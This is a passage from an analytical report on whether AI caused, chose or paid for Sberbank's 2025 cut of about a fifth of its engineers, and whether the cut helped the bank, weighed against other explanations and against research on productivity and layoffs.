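| AI washing | People in loss-making businesses or on finished projects | When revenue weakens or a project ends, often at other companies too | The same kinds of engineers, once there is money again |

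An engineer whose project was closed could fit any explanation in this table except substitution, so knowing who left would be weak evidence of whether AI caused the cut. The timing and the later hiring are better evidence.

### Whether AI chose who would go

The claim that AI selected which staff to cut has the most direct support, because Gref told Putin that the bank had used a multi-agent system to find inefficient staff. SIA.RU describes a smaller role for AI. It reports that Sberbank cut its central office by 20 percent as part of giving up ineffective projects, only some of which AI had identified.

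Using AI to select staff could also have affected the size of the cut. If managers expected to find 1,000 unnecessary posts but concluded from the system's results that there were 2,000, the bank would have cut more because of AI, even though AI did none of the engineers' work. If the bank set the 20 percent figure before the review, the system affected only which engineers lost their jobs.

### Whether AI replaced the engineers

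The best-known evidence that AI replaced staff is Gref's remark in February 2026 about "eliminating people from all processes". Interfax reports that he was talking about banking, where he saw no function that AI could not take over within five years. He said a decision about a company now took five to seven minutes on average, and losses from risk were 60 percent lower than when people handled the process. These are reasons to employ fewer loan officers, but they don't show that the bank needs fewer engineers to build and maintain such systems.

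Gref has long expected automation to eliminate jobs. In 2016, according to The Moscow Times, he forecast that AI would make 80 percent of Sberbank's decisions within about five years and that tens of thousands of people would lose their jobs. He said computers were already making about half of the decisions that people had made five years earlier. But in 2026 he said the number of engineers had still been "growing exponentially" three years before. So for most of that period, the bank was automating decisions and hiring more engineers at the same time.

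Russian reports that credit AI with removing a specific kind of job at Sberbank refer to managers who oversaw regional branches. No comparable figure for engineers is known.

#### What tools the engineers had

Sberbank makes its own coding assistant, GigaCode. It presented GigaCode 2.0 in the summer of 2025, according to www1.ru's *Sber Earned 30 Billion Rubles from Implementing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then the group's headcount had been falling for months. The bank does not appear to have published how many of its engineers used GigaCode in 2025 or how much time it saved. CNews reported in June 2026, after the cut, that the engineers were using agents more often than chat.

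The Russian FinTech Association reports in *ИИ-трансформация разработки* (2026) that 92 percent of developers use AI tools at work or plan to. This figure is little help in judging whether AI caused the cut, because it includes developers who only plan to use the tools and so have not yet saved their employers any time with them.

Gref later said that AI agents were not ready for complex tasks in autumn 2025, which is also evidence against the idea that AI replaced the engineers. Assistants that suggest a few lines of code might still have saved time, but they would have had to save a lot of it to make up for a 20 percent cut in staff.

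#### How much faster engineers would have to work

If 100 engineers are cut to 80 and the amount of work stays the same, each of the 80 has to do 25 percent more, which means every piece of work has to take 20 percent less time.

To make up for a 20 percent cut in staff, AI tools would have to save 20 percent of engineers' total working time, which includes meetings, design and tracing faults. If engineers spend 40 percent of their time writing code and AI speeds up only that part, they would have to write code twice as fast. The tools would have to save even more time if the bank also wanted more software each year.

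Experiments on the AI tools of that period produced very different results. Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024). The trials covered 4,867 developers, and the companies gave a randomly chosen group of them access to an AI assistant. Those with access completed about 26 percent more tasks, with a margin of error running from roughly 6 to 46 percent.

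Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a research group that evaluates AI, got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI. In a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools, developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI. The margin of error included no effect, but the true gain may have been larger because some developers withheld the tasks they most wanted to do with AI.

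Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a model to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million code changes that 160,097 developers made in their ordinary work. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and had raised developers' output of code by only 3.6 percent.

| Study | Effect of AI | Engineers needed for the work of 100 |
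|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more tasks completed | 79 |
| Becker and colleagues | 19% more time per task | 119 |
| METR's second experiment, original developers | 18% less time per task | 82 |
| Daniotti and colleagues | 3.6% more code contributed | 97 |

The last column is a simple conversion that treats each result as if it applied to the whole job. The two most favorable results come close to a 20 percent cut, so substitution on this scale was not impossible in 2025. But Sberbank would have needed to get nearly the best results then on record, with its own tools, early enough to cut the staff that year.

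Managers may also have overestimated how much time the tools saved. The consulting firm BCG (2025) reported that about half of the users of specialised coding tools saw productivity gains of more than 20 percent. In METR's first experiment, developers who took longer with AI still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. A bank that relied on such impressions could cut a fifth of its engineers because of AI and then find that the remaining staff couldn't do all the work.

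#### What has happened to developers' jobs

In the United States, AI seems to have affected young developers first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20 percent between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025. Employment of older developers held up much better. The technology industry had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so AI probably does not explain the whole fall.

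If something similar had happened at Sberbank, the bank would mainly have stopped hiring juniors, but Gref's phrase "living people" suggests that existing staff left too. The bank hasn't published the ages and experience levels of those who left, which would be useful evidence.

In slides from June 2026, the Bank of Russia concluded that, across all occupations, AI had so far had a modest effect on productivity and an even smaller one on employment. It drew on a survey of companies, Yotzov and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026), in which the companies expected larger effects over the next three years. Averages can hide large cuts at a few companies, and Sberbank spends far more on AI than most.

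#### Sberbank's own study of AI and jobs

In November 2026 Sberbank's economists and the All-Russian Research Institute of Labour published a study of which jobs AI could take over. According to Kommersant's *ИИ сэкономит зарплату* (2026), they analysed 19 million job advertisements in 436 occupations and identified 45,500 typical tasks. They sorted the tasks into three categories: rule-following tasks, which AI can do without a person; tasks that involve decisions, which AI can help people with; and physical tasks, which AI doesn't change.

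On this basis, AI could fully replace 13 percent of Russian workers, or 9.4 million people, including sales staff, accountants and executive assistants. Another 38 percent, or 27.9 million, would have to reorganise their work to do it with AI. The study puts engineers in this larger group, along with managers, teachers and doctors.

This doesn't clearly show that the bank's own economists reject the idea that AI replaces engineers. "Engineer" in Russian job advertisements covers people who design bridges and maintain factory equipment, while Gref presumably meant mainly software engineers, and Kommersant's examples do not include programmers. Programmers may be in the same group, but the evidence is indirect. They are often well paid, and according to the news agency Tatar-inform, the study found that AI could help people with about 85 percent of the tasks in the best-paid tenth of jobs.

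The other problem is that employers may need fewer people even in jobs AI can't fully take over. Meduza's *AI could replace 13% of Russian workers, according to Sberbank study* (2026) reports that AI could free up 27 percent of Russia's total wages, or about 25 trillion of 91 trillion roubles a year. Replacing 13 percent of workers would save 13 percent of wages if those workers earned average pay. The saving would probably be smaller, because the work AI can automate is concentrated in jobs paying 62,000 to 75,000 roubles a month, which is not high. At least half of the 27 percent must therefore come from jobs that people keep doing with AI's help. An employer can use the time saved to get more done or to cut staff.

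The Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research centre, lists application programmers among about 50 occupations under pressure from both AI and older kinds of automation. They are also among the ten most exposed occupations in research by the AI company Anthropic, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic reveals 10 professions most vulnerable to AI* (2026). Economists at Moscow's Higher School of Economics think AI could affect nearly a third of Russian jobs but consider the threat of full automation negligible, Vedomosti reported in August 2026.

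All these studies estimate which jobs AI could change. They can't show that it had already replaced a fifth of one bank's engineers in 2025. Together with the trials, they suggest that replacement by AI may have contributed to the cut but was probably not the main cause.

### Whether the savings paid for AI

Sberbank's spending on AI was already rising before the planned jump from 150 billion roubles in 2025 to 350 billion in 2026. Interfax quotes Gref as saying that the bank invested just over 100 billion in 2024 and planned to invest 600 billion over the three years. (The $1 billion a year he mentioned to Putin fits the 2024 figure better. At the exchange rate The Moscow Times used for the bank's 2025 profit, 150 billion roubles is nearly $2 billion.)

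The timing fits the funding claim well. Gref promised to complete the cut by 1 January, just as the AI budget was due to more than double. He also linked the two when he told Putin, moments after complaining about the cost of AI, that closing projects and cutting jobs freed up resources.

However, he did not want to pay for satellites, so he had a reason to make the budget sound tight and to present a cut already under way as a response to Putin's request for savings. He did not say the savings would go to AI.

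The bank could also have paid for AI without cutting staff. Gref expected AI of all kinds to bring in 1.4 trillion roubles over 2024 and 2025, more than five times what the bank invested in it during those years. Sberbank's profit in 2025 was a record, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Reports Record $22Bln Profit in 2025* (2026). So the strict form of the funding claim, that the bank had to save elsewhere to pay for AI, is almost certainly false.

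A weaker version is more convincing. Even at a rich company, a department that asks for 200 billion roubles more may have to offer savings in return. Nearly all the new money was going to generative AI, and Gref told journalists that these investments were not yet paying off. The bank had earned 30 billion roubles from generative AI in the first half of 2025, a pace of 60 billion a year, against spending of 150 billion. Managers under pressure to justify that gap might well have tried to save money on engineers, whose pay probably came from the same technology budget.

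The saving, guessed at 30 billion roubles a year, would cover about 60 percent of the rise in AI spending from 2024 to 2025, but far less of the rise planned for 2026. The cut could have helped to pay for AI, but most of the money had to come from elsewhere.

### What else could explain the cut

#### The slowdown

Gref told analysts in February 2026 that Russia's economic growth had fallen from 4.9 percent in 2024 to 1 percent in 2025 and that about 45 percent of industries had shrunk. He also said that low export prices and a strong rouble had put pressure on revenue, according to Interfax's *Sberbank awaits faster move towards 12% key rate* (2026). The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, gives the same growth figure in *Russian economy lost steam in 2025* (2026) and notes that Russia's key interest rate was still 16 percent at the end of the year.

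Fortune's *The CEO of a state-run Russian banking giant* (December 2024) reported that Sberbank's CEO already saw major signs of the slowdown. A bank that expects a bad year has a reason to stop projects that won't earn money soon, even if its profits are still rising. But BOFIT lists labour shortages among the limits on Russian output, and an employer that had trouble finding engineers would normally be reluctant to let them go.

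On 4 December 2026, Kommersant reported Gref's view that AI was the only way to raise productivity while the economy was cooling. If the bank held this view in 2025, it may have used AI to save money because the economy was slowing.

#### Layoffs at the subsidiaries

Some of the group's engineers lost their jobs in the January 2025 layoffs at its e-commerce businesses, which no one at the time attributed to AI. The layoffs affected the delivery services Kuper and Samokat, the online marketplace Megamarket and the logistics company SberLogistics.

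According to Meduza, a manager at Kuper told the newspaper Vedomosti that the e-commerce developer Ecom.tech planned to cut about 20 percent of its 8,000 IT workers, or roughly 1,600 people. A trade union estimated cuts of 30 to 50 percent of employees at the four companies. A recruiter told Vedomosti that Sberbank had stopped investing in Ecom.tech. Employees heard that the companies had to show they could make a profit, and a former employee said Megamarket's losses made the cuts there especially deep.

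The 20 percent may be a coincidence, but Ecom.tech's layoffs came in the same year as the cut in engineers, which Gref said in February 2026 had taken place "last year". If he was counting engineers across the group, his figure includes these layoffs. If he meant only the bank itself, it excludes them. In the earlier illustration, where the group cut 6,000 engineers, Ecom.tech's 1,600 would be more than a quarter of the total.

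Ecom.tech reportedly planned to cut interns and junior specialists first. Young developers also lost the most employment in the American data on AI, so a researcher who looked only at who left might mistake Ecom.tech's cost-cutting for replacement by AI.

Meduza cites a report by The Bell that companies across Russia, including the technology company VK, the telecoms company MTS and the property developer Samolet, were also dismissing IT specialists in December 2024. This fits the prediction in the AI washing row of the table, because companies with different businesses cut the same kind of staff at about the same time.

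#### The cut at VTB

The closest comparison is VTB, which planned to cut "a few percent" of its staff, citing efficiency. The Moscow Times' *VTB Plans Small-Scale Staff Cuts to Improve Efficiency* (2025) reports that the cuts would fall mainly on the operations and technology division and parts of the retail business. VTB's costs had risen from 42.9 percent of its income in the first ten months of 2024 to 48.1 percent in the same period of 2025.

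VTB's figure of a few percent was a share of all its staff, while Sberbank's 20 percent was a share of its engineers. If VTB cut 3 percent of its 112,000 employees and half of the cuts were in a technology division of 15,000 people (a guess), that division would lose 11 percent. Sberbank's group lost 5.3 percent of its staff in 2025, so the two banks may have made quite similar cuts and described them differently.

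VTB's example shows that a Russian bank could decide to cut technology staff in late 2025 without giving AI as the reason. But Sberbank may not have had the same motive, because VTB had a loss-making retail division and Sberbank was having its most profitable year.

#### The end of the migration

Between 2019 and 2025, Sberbank moved all its main computer systems to its own platform. Kirill Menshov, who heads the bank's technology division, entered the programme for a Russian industry prize. According to the presentation, CIPR Digital Awards' *Программа технологической трансформации Legacy To Platform (L2P) Сбербанка* (2026), the bank moved more than 800 old systems, 18 of them very large, and the work involved 718 teams. The aims included launching new products faster and depending less on American and European technology.

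A migration like this creates a temporary need for engineers. Boris has to keep the old payment system running while other engineers write the new one, copy the data and check that both systems give the same results. Once the bank switches off the old system, it no longer needs most of that work, and Boris may have nothing left to maintain, however good he is at his job.

The number of posts involved could be large. If the 718 teams had eight people each, the migration took up the equivalent of about 1,400 full-time engineers if they spent a quarter of their time on it, or about 5,700 if they spent all of it. The team size and the shares of time are guesses.

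This explanation accounts for several facts that substitution explains poorly: why engineers in particular became unnecessary, why this happened in 2025, and why their number had grown so fast before. It could also explain why the cuts reportedly fell on headquarters and its project teams.

But this explanation remains a hypothesis. Gref's quoted remarks do not connect the migration with the cut, and Menshov does not mention staff cuts in his presentation. He describes the end of the programme as the start of a new stage, with more generative AI and a move towards an "autonomous organisation", so the bank may have given many of the 718 teams new work. The replacement of foreign software may also have continued after December. AK&M's *Sber has transferred lending to legal entities from the foreign Pega Platform* (2026) reported one such replacement, in corporate lending, in February 2026.

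Sberbank could easily test whether the migration was an important cause of the cut by comparing the share of engineers who left migration teams with the share who left other teams. If the shares are about the same, it probably was not.

### Whether AI was a convenient explanation

By late 2025, more companies were naming AI when they cut jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025) cites Lufthansa, which planned to eliminate 4,000 administrative posts by the end of the decade, and the Dutch bank ING, where nearly 1,000 posts were at risk. Both listed AI alongside other reasons. In February 2026 the American payments company Block announced that it would cut 4,000 employees, nearly half its staff, and described the decision as a bet on how AI was changing productivity.

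Block cut jobs before it knew whether AI could make up for them, so its cuts were a bet on future productivity rather than a case where AI had already replaced workers. It had also roughly tripled its staff between 2019 and 2023, so it may have had too many people even without AI. Gref's remark about exponential growth in engineers suggests that Sberbank could also have had too many engineers.

Companies have good reasons to blame layoffs on AI. Saying that AI has made them more efficient sounds like progress, while saying they hired too many people admits a mistake and reporting weak sales worries investors. In January 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected that some companies were blaming AI for ordinary layoffs. It argued that if they were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, output per worker should have been growing faster than it was.

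It is hard to say how many of these explanations are true. The recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that American employers attributed to AI, out of 1.2 million announced, but it does not check the reasons employers give. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed service companies in its region that year, only 1 percent said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. Even a company that answered honestly could be wrong about what AI had done for it.

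Outsiders can sometimes check a company's claim that AI caused job cuts. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that managers had to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. Outsiders could check the bank's claim because it was specific and concerned a measurable amount of work.

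Gref made no such claim about the engineers, so AI washing is hard to prove or disprove here. He did have a motive for it. He was speaking at the bank's own AI conference, and Sberbank sells AI to other companies, so saying that its software had found a fifth of the reviewed staff inefficient also advertised its products. Blaming the cut on the software's findings also diverts attention from the managers who hired those people and approved their projects, though it did not divert Putin's.

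But he said in November that AI had helped to find inefficient staff. If that is true, as it may well be, he did not misrepresent AI's role. Headlines and summaries, such as www1.ru's, did more than he did to suggest that AI caused the cut. If the 20 percent includes the people dismissed from Kuper and Megamarket in January 2025, some of the engineers whose dismissal readers attribute to AI actually lost their jobs because an online marketplace was losing money.

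## Whether the cut improved the bank

The cut was a success if Sberbank now gets equal or better software output from fewer engineers, spends less than it would have without the cut, and doesn't have to replace anyone who later turns out to have been essential. Nobody can observe how the bank would have done had it kept them, so a good year is only weak evidence that the cut helped.

### Profit and costs

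Sberbank's profit rose 7.9 percent to a record 1.706 trillion roubles in 2025. In a statement quoted by The Moscow Times, Gref called the integration of AI "a key driver of our growth".

But most of the growth came from lending. Net interest income, the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, rose 18.5 percent to 3.55 trillion roubles, according to TASS's *Sber Group posts 7.9% rise in 2025 net profit under IFRS*. Net fee income fell 1.1 percent. In Sberbank's accounts, net interest income grew by 556 billion roubles, but profit grew by only 126 billion because loan losses and running costs also rose. The bank's loans to customers grew by 9 percent over the year, which has little to do with dismissing programmers.

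Even a perfectly chosen cut would hardly show in Sberbank's profit. The saving, guessed earlier at 30 billion roubles a year, is less than 2 percent of annual profit.

The cost-to-income ratio seems more relevant. It is the share of a bank's income that goes on staff and administration, before the bank deducts losses on loans. Sberbank puts its ratio at about 30 percent, far better than the 48.1 percent that The Moscow Times gave for VTB in the first ten months of 2025. However, the accounts imply almost the same ratio for the year before the cut:

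| Billion roubles | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income before loan losses | 3,540 | 4,134 | +16.8% |
| Staff and administrative expenses | 1,063 | 1,237 | +16.5% |
| Cost-to-income ratio | 30.0% | 29.9% | −0.1 points |

Expenses rose nearly as fast as income. Without a saving of 30 billion roubles, the 2025 cost-to-income ratio would have been about 30.7 percent, but a change in interest income could easily move the ratio by as much as that saving.

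Sberbank's cost-to-income ratio was 26.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 26.9 percent a year earlier, according to its *Результаты работы Группы Сбер по МСФО за 1 квартал 2026 года* (2026). Expenses still rose 15.8 percent, mainly because of marketing and the amortisation of intangible assets, which include software.

Amortisation can delay the effect of a cut on reported costs. When a company builds software for long-term use, accounting rules generally require it to record much of the development cost, including engineers' pay, as an asset and spread that cost over several years. If Sberbank does this with most of its software, only part of the 2025 saving has shown up in its expenses so far, and those expenses still include past pay for engineers who have left. Its intangible assets grew 40 percent in 2025, to 670 billion roubles.

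Cash payments for staff and administration are more encouraging. They rose by less than 1 percent in 2025, from 1,017 billion to 1,025 billion roubles, while the bank's income grew much faster. But the figures cover the whole group and depend on when the bank pays bonuses and bills, so they don't measure how much the bank saved on engineers.

### Output per worker

In March 2026, according to the Kremlin's transcript, Gref told Putin that Sberbank's labour efficiency had risen by about 10 percent, compared with the usual 6 to 7. He credited AI and new processes.

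Labour efficiency normally means output divided by the number of workers, so it can rise simply because there are fewer workers. Suppose 100 engineers maintain systems that earn the bank 1,000 million roubles a year, or 10 million per engineer. If the bank dismisses 20 of them and the systems keep running, income per engineer rises 25 percent, to 12.5 million. The rise would be the same whether the bank dismissed its 20 worst engineers or its 20 best, because this year's income comes from software the engineers have already written. If it dismissed the best, it will find out later, when new products are late or an old system fails.

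The same arithmetic applies to the whole group, whose headcount fell 5.3 percent in 2025. If output had stayed the same, that would have raised output per worker by 5.6 percent. For output per worker to rise 10 percent, output had to grow by only about 4 percent. If headcount is stable in a usual year, the fall in staff is more than enough to explain the difference between 10 percent and the usual 6 to 7 percent.

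Gref could still be right about the cause, since AI may have allowed fewer people to do the same work. But closing quiet branches would also raise the figure, and so would inflation or a wider interest margin if the bank measures output in roubles.

In a statement on the bank's results for the first nine months of 2026, Gref said that generative AI had become part of the work of practically every Sberbank engineer, and that the volume of development in September 2026 was 70 percent higher than a year earlier (В городе N, *Результаты работы Группы Сбер по МСФО за 9 месяцев 2026 года*, 2026).

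This is the best public evidence that the bank can manage with fewer engineers. Suppose it had largely finished cutting 100 engineers to 80 by September 2025 and has kept the number at 80 since. If each engineer did one unit of work then and does 1.7 now, the 80 produce 136 units, over a third more than the original 100 did.

Gref did not explain how the bank measures the volume of development. If it counts lines of code or changes, AI agents can raise the number without adding much useful software. The increase also came after most of the fall in the group's headcount, so it doesn't show that the engineers who left were unnecessary in 2025. If they had stayed and sped up as much as their colleagues, the bank would now be getting 170 units instead of 136. Whether the bank was right to give up those 34 units depends on how much useful work it had waiting.

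### What the bank did next

Gref announced the pause in February 2026, and there appear to be no public reports of new cuts among the bank's engineers between then and early December. Zvuk laid off staff in September, but CNews describes it as a former Sberbank subsidiary, so those layoffs are not evidence that the bank had resumed its cuts. Sberbank could still have reduced its engineering staff without an announcement by not replacing people who resigned.

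A pause could mean that the bank had reached its target or had found itself short of engineers. Gref's remark that the bank needed to move on in principle makes the second explanation less likely, but he may also have wanted to see how the remaining teams coped.

The bank did cut other jobs. In June 2026 Gref said it had reduced its "management personnel" by 65 percent, as Интерфакс's *Сбер сократил 65% позиций кураторов отделений в регионах за счет внедрения ИИ* (2026) reports. The press service then explained that he meant regional managers who oversee branches, and that most of them had moved to new roles in the company. This is a reason for caution about the engineering cut, because Gref again gave a percentage for a much broader group than the one affected, and most of the managers whose posts were cut stayed at the bank.

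Sberbank was also hiring more people for AI-related work and teaching employees in non-technical jobs to use AI, according to CNews. But of the 990 people it hired for such work in the first nine months of 2026, 62 percent were data labellers, who don't usually build software, and the other 374 were specialists.

These figures don't show whether the bank regretted the cut, because they cover only AI-related jobs. If it had dismissed people it needed, it would be looking for ordinary developers, testers and system administrators. The number of former employees it rehired would be more informative, but Sberbank does not appear to have published it.

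Gref plans to occupy displaced staff with new businesses, but in the remarks that RIA Novosti quotes, he did not name the businesses or say how many people they would employ. If AI took over the work of 5 percent of the roughly 200,000 people in the bank's network, 10,000 people would need something else to do, about ten times as many as the bank hired for AI-related work in the first nine months of 2026.

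### What research on layoffs would predict

Companies that cut jobs don't reliably become more profitable. In *Financial Consequences of Employment-Change Decisions in Major U.S. Corporations* (1997), Wayne Cascio, Clifford Young and James Morris examined 5,479 changes in employment at large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies that only cut jobs did not earn significantly higher returns than their industry average, while those that also restructured their assets did.

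Sberbank says it closed projects as well as cutting posts, which is a little like what the more successful group did. But James Guthrie and Deepak Datta found in *Dumb and Dumber* (2008) that job cuts hurt profitability more in growing, research-intensive industries, and software development is more like those industries than like steelmaking.

Such studies can make layoffs look worse than they are, because many companies cut jobs when they are already in trouble. Sberbank was not in trouble, so its results may well be better than average. It is more useful to look at how a cut can do damage.

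Employees who remain after a layoff may work less well. Matthias Heinz and colleagues tested this with temporary call-centre workers in *Measuring the Indirect Effects of Adverse Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity* (2020). When the employer laid off some workers between two shifts, the others' productivity fell by 12 percent compared with control groups, apparently because they thought the employer had acted unfairly.

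Suppose 80 of 100 engineers produce one unit of work each and the other 20 produce half a unit each. Dismissing the 20 lowers output by 10 units. If the remaining 80 then produce 12 percent less, the bank loses another 9.6 units, making the total loss almost twice what it expected. The 12 percent figure comes from a two-shift job, which is very different from a career at a bank, and the effect may fade. But if perceived unfairness causes the drop, secret criteria and talk of "inefficient employees" would make it worse.

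Some of those who stay may then resign. In *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs* (2008), a study of American companies, Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg estimated that laying off 1 percent of staff was associated with a rise of about 31 percent in voluntary departures. For an employer that normally loses 10 engineers in 100 each year, that means 13. Sberbank's cut was much deeper, but multiplying the effect by 20 would be wrong. Other Russian companies were also dismissing IT specialists, so Sberbank's engineers had fewer places to go. Those who left were probably the ones with the best offers, whom the bank would most want to keep.

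Staff cuts can also reduce innovation. In *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (1999), Teresa Amabile and Regina Conti studied a large American technology company that cut its staff by about 15 percent. Conditions for creative work got worse during the cut and recovered only partly in the months after it, and the number of new inventions fell by 24 percent. The study covers only one company, but its cut was close in size to Sberbank's and its work was similar.

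The effects of lost knowledge take the longest to appear. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimated how many developers would have to leave before a project was in serious trouble. The estimate was one or two for 65 percent of the 133 popular open-source projects they studied. A bank should be less exposed because it can require documentation and deputies, but it faces the same risk if only one engineer understands an old payment system.

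As the earlier example showed, a single system like his could easily run for five years without him. The bank would notice the effect much sooner across many systems. If it dismissed the maintainers of 50 such systems, and this raised each system's yearly risk of a breakdown from 2 to 10 percent, it should expect five breakdowns a year instead of one. The four extra breakdowns would cost 800 million roubles, at 200 million each, while the dismissals would save 300 million in salaries.

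By December 2026, Sberbank should know whether morale fell and whether resignations rose. It should also have early evidence on breakdowns, but the effect on new products may take another year or two to become clear.

### Gref's case for going further

The argument for employing fewer engineers is much better now than in 2025. Kommersant reports that in December 2026 Gref called AI the only way to raise productivity and said the old model of growth was exhausted for lack of resources. Labour shortages strengthen his argument, because an engineer Sberbank doesn't need could do valuable work for another employer.

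Gref can also point to a system the bank already uses in all its divisions. According to Интерфакс, it checks the bank's data for deviations in real time, sets managers tasks for the next day or week, and reports uncorrected errors to their superiors. Gref said the bank now made about a quarter as many operational errors. When a very experienced executive refused to adopt the system, the bank agreed to run it alongside him for six months. After three months, Gref said, the executive admitted that he had no chance against it. He later took a government job and brought the system with him.

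The case for cutting engineers rests mainly on the 70 percent increase in their output. If the bank needs 20 percent more software than a year ago and each engineer produces 70 percent more, 71 engineers can do what 100 did. Keeping the other 29 would cost money every year and leave them in jobs with little future. A bank with record profits can afford to retrain them or pay them generously to leave, but it may not be able to if it waits for a crisis. The bank moved most of the branch managers to new roles, which suggests it can find other work for people when it tries.

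The trial with the executive is weak support for this because it involved one manager and concerned running branches rather than writing software. Gref is also the only source for it, and he did not say what the two sides competed on. The arithmetic about engineers is stronger, but it depends mostly on how much more software the bank wants. When software gets cheaper, projects that used to cost too much become worthwhile. If the bank has enough such projects to use 70 percent more development, it has no surplus engineers. Its history gives some reason to expect this, because for years it hired more engineers while automating its decisions.

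Even if Gref is right about the number, the bank still has to choose the right people. He said in December that people would keep setting goals, making decisions and taking responsibility for results, while technology took over routine work. For engineers, that means deciding what to build and checking what the AI agents have written. Vera does this kind of work, and it leaves few traces in the records. The more code each remaining engineer has to oversee, the more her dismissal would harm the bank.
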